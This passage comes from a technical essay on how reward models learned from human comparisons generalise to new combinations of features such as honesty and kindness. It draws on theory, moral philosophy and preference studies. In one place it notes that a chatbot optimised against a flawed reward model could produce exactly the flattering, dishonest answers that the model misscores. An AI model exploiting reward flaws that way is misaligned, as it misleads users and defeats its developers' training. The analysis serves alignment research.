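A more strongly encoded feature gets a larger weight, and that weight multiplies a larger signal, so the feature's strength affects the reward twice. If the network encodes friendliness twice as strongly as honesty, friendliness receives four fifths of the credit, or 2.4 of the 3 points, and honesty receives the other 0.6. The model fits its training comparisons perfectly, but it predicts that people will choose a blunt honest answer over a friendly dishonest one only 14% of the time.

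If people chose the friendly honest answer every time, training would keep increasing its lead in score without limit. Friendliness's share would still be four fifths and honesty's one fifth, because the weights would grow in the same direction. The shares would differ if the weights didn't start at zero, since these comparisons never correct an initial tilt towards one feature at the expense of the other. A small overlap between the two features' directions makes little difference. With a cosine of 0.1 between them, honesty's share rises from 20% to 22%.

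This calculation is for an idealised model, and experiments are needed to show whether language models divide credit in the same way. The Deep Value Benchmark, discussed in a later section, tests them on choices in which a value and a style first appear in the same option and then in different options.

### Comparisons that span the features

The two-feature case extends to any linear reward $r(x,y) = w \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ lists $d$ features of the prompt and answer. A comparison of answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ gives information about $w$ only through the difference $\phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$. The training data determine the result of a new comparison if and only if its difference is a weighted sum of training differences. They determine every possible comparison only if the training differences span the whole feature space.

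This takes at least $d$ independent differences, so an additive score over thirty features needs 30 kinds of comparison, and one with all pairwise interactions needs 465. People's choices vary, so each kind also needs repeating. About 100 judgements of a closely matched pair estimate its log-odds with a standard error of 0.2, which brings the totals to roughly 3,000 and 46,500 judgements. Both totals are small for a preference dataset, but somebody has to know the features and choose the comparisons accordingly.

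To teach anything about a feature, a dataset must also include pairs whose two answers differ in that feature. A dataset could contain all sixteen kinds of answer to the amateur writer and teach nothing about honesty if the two answers in every pair were equally honest. This could easily happen when the same chatbot writes both.

Uselis and colleagues, whose theorem on factored encodings is described in the first section, consider two kinds of training set for $k$ yes-or-no features. One has $k + 1$ chosen cases, consisting of a starting case and $k$ others that each differ from it in one feature. The other has any $2^{k-1} + 1$ cases, just over half of the total. For the writer's question, which has four features, that means five chosen answers or any nine of the sixteen. An arbitrary eight might not be enough, because all eight could be honest, leaving no dishonest answer to learn from.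 With thirty features the numbers are 31 and about 537 million, so choosing examples carefully greatly reduces how many are needed. Uselis and colleagues study models that identify features, but the same geometry applies to models that score answers, provided that the comparisons link all the chosen answers.

### How well training comparisons cover the test

Spanning is all or nothing, whereas the example with 100 exceptions in 10,000 comparisons lies in between. Pukdee and colleagues measure such cases with a quantity they call connectivity:

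$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \inf_{f,g}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}(f - g)}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two different score functions the model could learn, and $\Delta f$ is the difference between the scores $f$ gives the two answers in a comparison. The numerator measures how much $f$ and $g$ differ on the training comparisons, and the denominator measures how much they differ on test answers to the same prompt. Connectivity is low if two score functions can be almost the same on the training comparisons but very different on the test answers.

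Suppose the test contains friendly honest, blunt honest, friendly dishonest and blunt dishonest answers equally often. If every training comparison compares a friendly honest answer with a blunt dishonest one, connectivity is 0. It rises to 0.08 if 1% of the comparisons are instead between a blunt honest answer and a friendly dishonest one, and to 4 if half of them are.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the guaranteed accuracy of a reward model depends on connectivity and on margins, the true gaps between scores. Their error bound is inversely proportional to connectivity, but when margins are large, a moderate error doesn't reverse the order of two answers. In simulations with 16 items, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. Choosing comparisons to increase connectivity helped only when the margins were large enough.

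They also trained four reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset. Each model was a linear score on top of a frozen language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four on the same test set from UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests, which another reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
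| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, and both have low connectivity to the general test set. SHP does better than both despite smaller margins, which fits the theory. But PKU-SafeRLHF does slightly better than HH-RLHF, with similar margins and about a quarter of the connectivity. Four datasets and one test set aren't enough to show how closely accuracy follows connectivity. The experiment also doesn't isolate new combinations of features, so it supports the general idea that coverage matters but doesn't directly test the two-feature argument.

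### Comparisons that no single score can fit

So far there has always been a correct score to find, but there may not be one when many people supply the comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers and two yes-or-no features. In terms of the writer's question, suppose two thirds of people prefer blunt honesty (A) to friendly dishonesty (B), two thirds prefer friendly dishonesty to friendly honesty (C), and two thirds prefer friendly honesty to blunt honesty. This can happen even if each person is perfectly consistent, as when three equally large groups rank the answers A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B.

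A score would need three gaps of $\ln 2$, about 0.69 each, for a total of 2.08. But the gaps between scores around a circle always add up to zero, so no score fits.

Suppose the network encodes only honesty. The two honest answers then look identical and must get the same score, so the model predicts an even split between them instead of two to one. Dong and colleagues call the error from merging different answers embedding loss. If the network encodes both features, embedding loss disappears, but the circle remains and causes an error they call agreement cost. They prove that any reward model's training loss exceeds the lowest loss any predictor could reach by exactly the sum of these two errors. As an embedding becomes richer, embedding loss falls and the lower bound on agreement cost rises.

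In the three-answer example, the two errors are the same size, about 0.057 of excess loss per comparison. The best score gives all three answers equal points whether the network encodes one feature or both, so encoding both only changes which of the two errors accounts for the loss.

There seems to be a limit to how much the tradeoff can matter, because a scoring function on a richer embedding doesn't have to use the added distinctions, so its best possible loss on the same comparisons can't be higher than before. Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of dimensions, in simulated data and in ratings of jokes and sushi. This is presumably because of how they fitted the scores, or because of weighting, rather than because richer encodings inevitably increase the loss. Their decomposition does establish that encoding more features cannot remove disagreement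 of this kind, so a persistent error on new combinations doesn't necessarily mean that the network lacks a feature.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that, at least in a standard model with normally distributed preferences, comparisons of two answers at a time cannot reveal whether people who like one answer also tend to like another. Suppose people split evenly on every pair among A, B and C. If how much someone likes one answer is unrelated to how much they like the others, each answer is the favourite of a third of them. If the people who like A are almost exactly those who like B, then C is the favourite of half, and A and B of a quarter each. Choices between two answers look the same in both cases, but choices of the best of three differ, and the paper shows that these are enough to recover the correlations.

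### What similarity does with a missing combination

The kernel models that Lippl and Stachenfeld analysed can only add up parts when they score a new combination, as the first section mentioned. With two features, the score of a training case is

$$f_1(v) + f_2(s) + f_{12}(v,s)$$

where the last term belongs to the exact combination. This term lets the model fit any judgement at all on its training cases, including a dislike of flattery. For a combination that was absent from training, the last term is zero because no example has ever changed it, which leaves $f_1(v) + f_2(s)$. If $c = -2$, the model has no way of finding out.

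Even if people's judgements are additive, the model usually gets the sum wrong for new combinations. Lippl and Stachenfeld attribute this to what they call a memorization leak. The smallest-norm solution spreads credit over everything that could explain the training data, including the exact combinations it contains, and the credit given to those combinations doesn't carry over to new ones.

The example with leads of 2 and 1 shows the size of the effect. Let $q$ be the portion of an answer's encoding that represents its exact combination, with the rest divided equally between the two features. The smallest-norm weights then predict that the friendly honest answer will lead the baseline by $3/(1+2q)$ points. If $q = 0$ the lead is 3, the correct sum. If $q = 0.2$ it is 2.14, which barely puts the friendly honest answer ahead of the blunt honest one at 2 points. People would prefer the friendly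 one 73% of the time, but the model predicts 54%. A developer who uses such scores to pick the best of several answers would therefore tend to get familiar combinations. If $q = 1$ the model is a look-up table, and the new answer gets the average score of the three familiar ones, a lead of 1. (That is the right answer when $c = -2$, but only by coincidence.)

Lippl and Stachenfeld derive a similar formula for adding numbers. With numbers from −4 to 4 and the same $q$ of 0.2, a model trained on all pairs that contain a zero outputs two thirds of the true sum for new pairs. The fraction rises to 91% if the training set instead has all pairs that contain any of five numbers.

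When there are three or more features, a model can use terms for smaller combinations to apply some interactions to new cases. Lippl and Stachenfeld use a task in which a context determines which of two other features gives the correct response. Reward models face the same problem when the type of request determines whether length or formality matters. A kernel model can represent this rule with terms that combine context and feature, but it may learn a shortcut instead. In the hardest version of the task, the context alone predicted two thirds of the training responses. Many models relied on the context, memorised the exceptions, and got every new combination wrong. When the context predicted only nine sixteenths of the responses, models with most kinds of encoding generalised correctly.

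Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained ordinary image networks, whose internal encodings could change during training, on pictures of digits and objects. The networks' scores for new sums were compressed in roughly the way the theory predicted, and larger training sets reduced the compression. On the task with a context, the networks did worse than chance on new combinations in the hardest version and better than chance in the easier ones. So the theory describes more than the simplified models it was built for, but Lippl and Stachenfeld give no quantitative bounds for deep networks and did not test large language models.

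This kind of model cannot make some judgements correctly, even in principle. Suppose a good answer must be in the same language as the question, so a match should score 1 and a mismatch 0. Take two languages whose pairings were all missing from training. If each score is the sum of one part for the question's language and one for the answer's, the two matching pairs must have the same total as the two mismatched pairs, but the correct totals are 2 and 0.

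### Whether new combinations require separate encodings

Uselis and colleagues ask what an encoding must be like for new combinations to work. The proof of their theorem (conditions in the first section) uses the fact that training a linear readout on the logistic loss tends towards the readout with the widest margin between the two classes. For the readout's probabilities not to depend on the training set, every training case must lie exactly on the edge of that margin. Changing an answer's friendliness then cannot move it closer to or further from the boundary for honesty, so each feature must shift the encoding by a fixed amount in its own direction, at right angles to the others. In their setting, encodings of this form are also sufficient for new combinations to work.

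Real encodings fall some way short of the theorem's conditions. In a range of pretrained image models, a sum of one vector per feature accounted for 40% to 60% of the relevant variation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The average cosine between directions for different features was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. When readouts were trained on a tenth of all combinations, models whose encodings were closer to such a sum also did better on new combinations. This is a correlation across existing models, so it doesn't show that the sum-like structure caused the better performance, but the results do show that useful generalisation is possible without meeting the conditions exactly.

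Separate encodings also don't protect against confounded features. In the example where friendliness received four fifths of the credit, the two directions were exactly at right angles. The failure occurred because the comparisons never varied one feature without the other. The theorem excludes such training sets.

### When training changes the whole network

Most of the exact results above assume that the encoding stays fixed while training adjusts a final layer, but developers usually fine-tune the whole network. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes two regimes for such training. In the lazy regime, the parameters barely move, and training is equivalent to fitting a kernel model with a fixed measure of similarity. In the rich regime, the encoding adapts to the task, which can greatly reduce the data needed if the original encoding suited the task badly.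 The initial scale of the parameters, the learning rate and the width of the network determine which regime applies. Lippl and Stachenfeld cite evidence that kernel models describe fine-tuning accurately under some conditions, so their theory may be a fair approximation for some reward models and a poor one for others.

The difference between rich and lazy learning matters most for judgements that a fixed measure of similarity cannot extend to new cases. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) trained small networks to tell whether two symbols were the same or different. Rich networks reached the best possible accuracy on new symbols once training included enough different ones. Lazy networks couldn't develop the internal structure that the rich ones used, and the number of training symbols they needed depended much more on input size. A fully fine-tuned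 reward model might likewise learn that an answer should match the language of the question, and apply this to languages that were never paired in its training data.

Fine-tuning violates other assumptions too. Similarity between real texts depends on much more than the number of features they share. Training starts from a language model with its own tendencies, so the smallest-norm argument doesn't apply directly. The network can also create features, such as "honest and friendly", that weren't on the developers' list. Thirty well-chosen comparisons would then no longer be enough, because they determine the score function only if it is assumed to be additive in the original thirty features. For the same reason, connectivity can't increase when the model can learn more score functions.

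It would be natural to hope that an adaptable encoding would at least divide credit more sensibly between honesty and friendliness. In the simplest case it doesn't. Suppose training adjusts the strengths $\alpha_v$ and $\alpha_s$ as well as the final weights, which again start from zero. In the limit of small steps, both weights and both strengths grow by common factors:

$$w_i = \alpha_i(0)\sinh\tau, \qquad \alpha_i = \alpha_i(0)\cosh\tau$$

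where $i$ stands for either feature, $\alpha_i(0)$ is its initial strength and $\tau$ measures the progress of training. Each feature's contribution is still proportional to the square of its initial strength, so friendliness still gets four fifths.

Larger networks may behave differently, in either direction. A language model has been trained on many texts in which honest people are blunt and friendly people lie, and this may affect how strongly it encodes each feature. But if the more honest response is also the friendlier one in every comparison, any two score functions that agree on those comparisons have the same training loss, however flexible the network is. Which one the developers get then depends on pretraining, the architecture and the details of optimisation.

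## Whether human judgements are themselves sums of parts

The last section said that reward models may fail to learn the interaction between honesty and friendliness in training. How much that matters depends on how people judge. If their judgements are close to sums of parts, an additive reward model will score most new combinations correctly. If they aren't, a reward model that has learned those judgements perfectly won't be additive, so the interactions in it aren't a fault.

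Since at least 1903, moral philosophers have offered examples of judgements that are not sums of parts. More recently, researchers have had enough recorded choices to estimate how much accuracy a model loses by treating judgements as sums.

### Objections from moral philosophy

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. In his main example, a beautiful object has little value if nobody perceives it, and awareness by itself has little value, but a person's awareness of a beautiful object has great value. He also thought that although crime and pain are both bad, a crime together with deserved punishment might be less bad than the crime alone.

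We can make the values add up again in any such example by choosing different parts, but the definitions of those parts then include the interaction. For instance, "deserved pain" could be a part with a positive value, but someone would have to look at the rest of the case first to find out whether the pain is deserved. The section on preference rankings did the same thing when it replaced kindness with "fitting tone".

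Shelly Kagan's *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) criticises a common way of arguing from pairs of cases. In the best-known pair, from James Rachels, Smith drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, while Jones, who has the same plan, finds his cousin already drowning and watches him drown. Jones seems as bad as Smith, and Rachels concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Kagan objects that this conclusion assumes that a factor which makes no difference in one case makes no difference in any. The assumption would hold if the moral status of an act were a sum with one term per factor. But killing may be much worse than letting die when the victim is innocent, and no worse when the victim is an attacker and the killer acts in self-defence. Self-defence would then multiply the wrong of killing by zero instead of adding a positive term that outweighs it.

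Testing a reward model by changing one feature of one answer has the same problem. The change in score measures the feature's effect in that answer, and that effect carries over to other answers only if the score is additive.

A defender of addition could reply that Smith and Jones are both so wicked that people stop distinguishing between them. Killing might still add its usual amount on a scale without a ceiling, such as log-odds. Moving from 98% to 99% agreement adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, nearly as much as moving from 50% to 67%. The defender could also turn products into sums by taking logarithms. That works if every factor is positive, but Kagan treats self-defence as a factor of zero, and zero has no logarithm.

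Jonathan Dancy goes further in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), arguing that a consideration that favours an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. If I borrow a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it to you, but Dancy says I no longer have any if I learn that you stole it from the library. His example of a reversal is about belief. That something looks red is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue.

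Dancy and Moore disagree about whether a part's value changes when it is combined with others. Moore thought that each part keeps its value in every whole, and that the combination adds a value of its own. In the formula from the first section, $3h - k + 2hk$, kindness would always be worth −1, and honesty and kindness together would add 2. Dancy would say that kindness itself changes from a fault to a merit when it is combined with honesty. Both readings give the same scores, so no test of a reward model's outputs could support one over the other.

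The usual reply to Dancy is that he hasn't stated the whole reason. Perhaps the reason to return the book is that I borrowed it from its rightful owner, and that reason always counts the same. Dancy answers that the list of things that could cancel a reason has no obvious end, and that the absence of a theft isn't part of the reason to return the book. I find Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge's reply in *Principled Ethics* (2006) more useful here. They accept that reasons can vary with context but point out that the variation can follow a general rule. One such rule, which is short and general but not additive, is that pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering.

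These examples don't show how common or large such interactions are. Philosophers look for striking cases, and a score could have a few of these and still be additive in nearly all other cases.

### Values without a common scale

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss concepts such as honesty, helpfulness and beauty, which both describe something and evaluate it. Philosophers call these thick concepts, in contrast to thin ones such as "better", which evaluate something without describing it much. Tan and colleagues see good reasons to use thick concepts as the features of a reward function, but they warn that applying one can take a lot of work. To decide whether an action is helpful, someone has to estimate what the other person is trying to do and then judge whether the action contributed to it. To decide whether a research paper is novel, they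 have to compare it with a whole field.

A sum of thick judgements, such as helpfulness, may have few terms even though those terms depend on interactions between simpler features. A full solution to a problem helps someone who needs the answer but may not help a student who needs practice. The effect of fullness on helpfulness then depends on the reader's aim, but a given degree of helpfulness might still add the same amount to the score in both cases.

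Tan and colleagues also doubt that all values share a scale. They describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Such a person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary abroad should settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. A reward model can't represent this hesitation, because when two scores are equal, raising either one slightly breaks the tie.

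However, people still choose when they have to, and developers train reward models on those choices. A reward model could therefore predict choices well while misrepresenting how people feel about them. Tan and colleagues concede that utility functions can be approximately right.

Their alternative is a three-stage model of human decisions. A person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs the results against each other where possible, in a way that depends on the context, and then decides. A reward model that worked like this would have a factored representation because it kept the judgements separate, but its score wouldn't be additive because the weights would vary with context.

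### Choices about self-driving cars

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) describes the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. One of two groups dies whichever option they choose. The groups contain characters such as doctors, children, criminals and dogs, who may be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians may be crossing legally or illegally. Because the designers combined the characters in so many ways, the data are unusually good for testing whether people judge a group by adding up the values they place on its members.

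Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, analysed a subset of the roughly forty million decisions. Their simplest choice model gives each character a value, adds up the values in each group, and turns the difference into a probability of saving one group rather than the other. They compared such models with a neural network, which can learn any interaction. With this much data, the network predicted choices better than the simple sum.

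Agrawal and colleagues then used the network to improve the simple additive model. Raw data on any single dilemma are noisy, so a model's largest errors on them are often due to chance. The researchers looked for dilemmas on which the additive model disagreed with the network, since those errors were probably avoidable. Many of these dilemmas involved groups that differed as a whole, for example in age or sex. Adding principles about such differences improved the model, so the values of the individual characters weren't enough to predict people's judgements.

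Particular features also interacted. People protected criminals less than other humans, and they held characters more or less responsible for crossing illegally depending on the character's age. Adding terms for such interactions brought the interpretable model closer to the network.

People's judgements weren't a plain sum, but researchers could name the main exceptions, which is fairly good news for compact descriptions. It helped that the website's designers had chosen the features, since nobody has such a list for a short story or a mathematical proof.

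### What written criteria leave out

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to build the list automatically. They collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts in coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. People had made these judgements in the ordinary course of things, by accepting papers, merging code, awarding prizes or voting for jokes. The researchers turned the judgements into 42 prediction tasks, but made comparisons across tasks using only the 28 for which they had a complete set of models.

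For each task the team built three predictors:

- The first uses only programs that check the text, for instance by running tests on code or measuring length.
- The second adds written criteria, each of which a language model applies after reading the whole text.
- The third is a language model trained directly on the texts and the outcomes. The team trained versions with and without the criterion scores and reported the better one.

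Four automated methods proposed the criteria. One, AutoMetrics, shows a language model some texts with their outcomes and asks what might explain the difference. Spangher and colleagues then showed the model the texts that the resulting criteria misjudged and asked again. Another method, HypotheSAEs, breaks a network's internal encoding of the texts into many features, keeps those that best predict the outcome, and asks a language model what the texts with each feature have in common. One criterion for an accepted mathematical answer was "every inference warranted, no jumps", and one for a popular story was that it could be read aloud without stumbling. The team refined the wording of each criterion and selected the most useful ones by sparse regression, which fits a weighted sum and drops terms that add little.

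They measured success by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen text that people didn't prefer. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of predictable preference that the criteria capture is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{text}} - 0.5}$$

For votes on short stories, the criteria reached 0.665 and the model trained on the text reached 0.792, so the criteria captured 57% of what was predictable above a baseline of 0.5.

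By field, the criteria captured at least 85% in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Individual tasks varied more, and the criteria missed up to 26% in mathematics and 28% in coding. They explained votes on Reddit jokes better than the team had expected, capturing about 85%. Programs alone often did badly. For example, checks of mathematical correctness predicted which answer the asker accepted with an AUC of at most 0.55, compared with about 0.65 for the written criteria.

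Searching for more criteria would probably not have closed the gap with the text model. Spangher and colleagues estimated the value of undiscovered criteria from how often new ones still turned up. For story votes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, close to the estimated ceiling of 0.668. In peer review, better wording of the criteria raised the AUC by at most 0.05, and the best criteria model still scored 0.08 below the text model.

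Factors other than taste explain some of the gap. When and where authors posted their stories predicted votes better than the text model did, and controlling for this reduced the gap from 0.097 to 0.037. Within groups of stories posted at similar points in a thread, the gap shrank by only about 30%, so the true reduction is probably between these two estimates. For jokes and press releases, a text model trained on earlier years lost most or all of its advantage on later ones. Spangher and colleagues claim to have ruled out several other explanations, but not to have measured tacit knowledge.

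One paper writes preference as the sum of a verifiable, an articulable and a tacit part. This sum divides up predictive accuracy, and one could divide it the same way even if people's judgements consisted entirely of interactions. It therefore doesn't show that the judgements themselves are additive.

### How much interactions between criteria add

An appendix to the same paper addresses additivity more directly. Spangher and colleagues kept the criterion scores fixed and changed how a model combined them, on three tasks. Two involved predicting which answers received a bounty on the question-and-answer sites Math Stack Exchange and Stack Overflow, and the third involved creative writing. All figures are AUC on texts held out from training.

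| Way of combining the criteria | Mathematics bounties | Programming bounties | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | .717 | .772 | .658 |
| Sum of one curve per criterion | .718 | .774 | .654 |
| Trees that can combine two criteria | .720 | .776 | .655 |
| Trees that can combine up to six | .720 | .776 | .639 |
| Average of the 50 most similar texts | .699 | .754 | .636 |

The model in the second row is still additive, since each criterion contributes separately, but it allows a criterion to matter more at one end of its range. Adding pairs of criteria to that model raised the AUC by .001, .002 and .001, according to the paper. Two other increments the paper gives for programming don't match its printed AUCs, but the pairwise ones do, allowing for rounding. A gain of .002 means that out of 1,000 pairs of a preferred and a non-preferred text, the model puts two more in the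 right order.

The method in the last row predicts people's judgements by looking for similar texts, which is a simple form of matching whole cases. It did worse than a weighted sum on all three tasks. But the comparison used a fixed set of criteria and a crude measure of similarity, and a large network's measure may be much better.

Spangher and colleagues also tried sorting texts into kinds and fitting separate weights for each, which should help if the criteria matter differently in different kinds of story. The AUC for story votes fell from .670 to .612, which they attribute partly to the small amount of data for each kind.

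I don't think the table shows that human judgements are additive to within a fraction of a percent, mainly because of how the team found the criteria. The search favoured anything that predicted the outcome, and sparse regression then favoured criteria that were useful as terms in a sum. Many of the remaining criteria already combine several things. One of the mathematical criteria is a "brief, inevitable, clear argument", and a brief argument that skips a step wouldn't satisfy it. As with "fitting tone", the interaction is inside the criterion, so it doesn't show up in the table.

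An average over all texts can also hide an interaction that matters a great deal in a few of them. Suppose people judge answers by $3h - k + 2hk$, where $h$ is 1 for an honest answer, $k$ is 1 for a kind one, and both are otherwise 0. Suppose also that half of all answers are kind and only 5% are dishonest. An additive model fitted to comparisons of randomly chosen answers will learn that kindness is good, because it is good in the 95% of answers that are honest. The model then misorders a pair only when both answers are dishonest and one is kind, which happens in about 0.2% of pairs that differ in honesty or kindness. Its overall accuracy is therefore only 0.1 percentage points below the best possible, even though it rewards kindness in every dishonest answer, where people penalise it. A chatbot trained to get high scores from such a model could produce exactly the answers that the model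 misjudges.

### Where the missing signal could be

The text model captures information that the criteria miss. When Spangher and colleagues tried to reconstruct its scores from the criteria, the median rank correlation across twelve tasks was only 0.56. For story votes, adding the part they couldn't reconstruct to the criteria model recovered 85% of the gap. Better ways of combining the same criteria scores are therefore unlikely to help much.

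The missing signal could consist of features that nobody had named, and an experiment with short summaries supports this. A language model summarised each story in 60 words without seeing the votes or the criteria, and the team trained a second model on the summaries alone. It reached an AUC of .771, compared with .665 for the criteria and .802 for a model trained on the full stories, so the summaries closed 77% of the gap between the two. Removing all evaluative language from the summaries made almost no difference in a smaller test. The signal seems to have come from what happens in a story. In a sample of 40, summaries of popular stories reported a comic twist or subversion more often (41% compared with 31%).

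Unnamed features don't seem to be the whole explanation, because naming them helped little. Language models and two human annotators read texts that were misjudged under the criteria and described what the criteria left out. Spangher and colleagues turned 89 of these descriptions into measurements, about half of which passed a manual check. Adding descriptions to the criteria narrowed the gap on six of fifteen tasks, by at most .025. The gap grew on most of the others, which they attribute to noise. In a separate attempt, criteria written to explain the misjudged texts did no better than placebo criteria.

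Alternatively, the criteria may be too coarse to express the interactions that matter. A twist might delight readers after a solemn opening but bore them in a story that is comic from the start. Scores for "contains a twist" and "solemn tone" wouldn't capture this if the effect depends on where in the story the tone changes. The model trained on summaries takes each one whole as input and could learn both new features and their interactions, so its success doesn't settle the question. A better test would be to fit an additive model and a model with interactions to the same facts extracted from the summaries.

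One group of tasks shows clear interactions with context. When Spangher and colleagues predicted which Reddit posts moderators would remove, criteria fitted within a single community carried 0.13 to 0.28 bits of information about the decision, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 bits for criteria fitted to several communities. A post that breaks the rules in one community may be a normal post in another. For story votes, however, fitting separate models to subfields hardly changed the gap, which was .126 with separate models and .124 with a single one.

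The gap affects which text a developer would pick. When the criteria and the text model disagreed about which paper was cited most, the text model was right 4.4 times as often. For accepted mathematical answers, the ratio was 1.4. The text model did better in 13 of 16 tasks. Reward models that add up separate scores, covered in a later section, could have the same problem, though it may come as much from what the scores leave out as from adding them.

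### How a wrong additive assumption can mislead

Researchers often assume additivity without checking it. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, cite a survey of 83 biomedical papers that needed to check whether a linear model was appropriate, of which only 15 did so directly. They also cite interviews about who should get priority for a donated kidney, in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. (A threshold on one criterion is still compatible with a sum of curves.)

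Kitch and Shah study evaluators who score several criteria and then give an overall rating, as reviewers do for academic papers. They assume only that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the overall rating. Many judgements that meet this condition are impossible to express as a sum. Suppose a reviewer grades soundness and contribution from 1 to 3, and makes these choices:

| Preferred paper | Rejected paper |
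|---|---|
| soundness 1, contribution 2 | soundness 2, contribution 1 |
| soundness 2, contribution 3 | soundness 3, contribution 2 |
| soundness 3, contribution 1 | soundness 1, contribution 3 |

The reviewer leans towards contribution when the papers are close, but prefers a sound, dull paper to an exciting, unsound one. These preferences seem reasonable, yet they can't come from adding up a fixed amount for each grade. Whatever the amounts are, adding the first two rows implies that soundness 1 with contribution 3 beats soundness 3 with contribution 1, whereas the reviewer prefers the opposite in the third row. Rescaling the total wouldn't help, because it leaves the order unchanged.

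Kitch and Shah prove two general results of this kind. For some evaluators, any additive model with curves puts at least a fixed fraction of all pairs in the wrong order, however many criteria or grades there are. For some evaluators, even a model with products of criteria has an average squared error above a fixed constant, provided each criterion has the same curve in every product. They call these errors as bad as random guessing "up to a constant factor", which means the guaranteed errors could be much smaller than those of random guessing. The theorems also concern the worst possible evaluator, so we can't tell from them whether any real reviewer or hotel guest is like that.

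In the same paper, Kitch and Shah developed a method that can fit any judgement meeting their condition but stays close to a linear model unless the data support something else. They tested it on Tripadvisor ratings, where guests score aspects of a hotel and then their whole stay. It predicted overall ratings significantly better than linear regression in every dataset, and cut the reducible error (the part a better model could remove) by up to 69%. They call the benefit modest compared with the noise in the ratings.

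A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. If noise contributes 1.00 to the squared error and the linear model's shape contributes 0.05, cutting the shape error by 69% reduces the total from 1.05 to about 1.02. Someone predicting one guest's rating would hardly notice. The shape error matters more to a developer who trains a chatbot on the scores, because training follows the shape of the learned function, however noisy the individual ratings are. The same effect may explain why the interactions in the Stack Exchange data look so small, since AUC there measures how well a model predicts individual, noisy outcomes.

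The condition that more of a good thing never hurts allows thresholds, and it allows a criterion to count for more or less depending on the others. But it also excludes the judgement that kindness can make a dishonest answer worse. The method Kitch and Shah propose would therefore fail on flattery too, unless someone first replaced kindness with a better criterion.

### What people say matters and what they reward

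Developers could avoid some of this work by asking people which features matter and how much. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* tests whether people's answers match their behaviour. Its 1,396 participants first rated the importance of seven attributes, such as factuality and creativity, and then scored 29,347 chatbot responses. Up to four chatbots answered each person's opening message, so the analysis could compare responses to the same request.

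Length had the strongest association with the scores, although the survey had no question about it. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a score 5.6 points higher out of 100. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with scores about 2 points lower. Because these features vary together, the associations don't show how changing length alone would affect the scores.

People who said an attribute was important to them didn't give noticeably more weight to the textual feature meant to measure it (the average difference was 0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.08). But they did give higher scores, by an average of 0.93 points, to chatbots that other participants perceived as strong on that attribute. So their stated priorities seem to have been about thick judgements such as "factual", which counting numbers and names in a response doesn't capture. A reward model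 might be closer to additive in such perceived qualities than in anything a program can count, but this study didn't test that.

The weights also changed with the request. Length counted for 1.7 points more in conversations about controversial topics, while relevance to the prompt counted for 1.4 points less. So no single set of weights fits all prompts, at least for these textual features, though the score for each individual prompt could still be additive.

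The weight on length also varied between people, with a standard deviation of 0.17 around an average of 0.23. Pooling people who weigh qualities differently can create interactions that are absent from each person's judgements. Suppose half of all people judge only by honesty, worth 4 points to them, and the other half only by kindness, also worth 4. Each person's score is additive. Against a harsh, dishonest answer, an answer with just one of the two qualities wins 74% of the time and an answer with both wins 98%. In log-odds, that is 1.05 for either quality alone and 4 for both, which looks like a large interaction. The interaction disappears when the two answers differ only in kindness, because the log-odds are then 1.05 whether both are honest or both are dishonest. Researchers who test human judgements for additivity should therefore compare answers that differ in only one quality, or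 follow individual people.

In the study's prediction test, a model built from decision trees put 0.76 percentage points more pairs of responses in the right order than a weighted sum trained on the same pairs and textual features. This gain is another estimate of what a weighted sum misses. The test doesn't separate interactions between features from nonlinear effects of single features, such as length that helps only up to a point, so interactions may account for all of the gain or hardly any of it.

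## Experiments that separate a value from the style it came with

If honesty and friendliness always occur together in the training comparisons, the comparisons can't show whether people wanted honesty or friendliness. To find out whether a model relies on a value or a style, researchers can deliberately show it choices in which the two always coincide, then test it on a choice between an option with only the value and an option with only the style.

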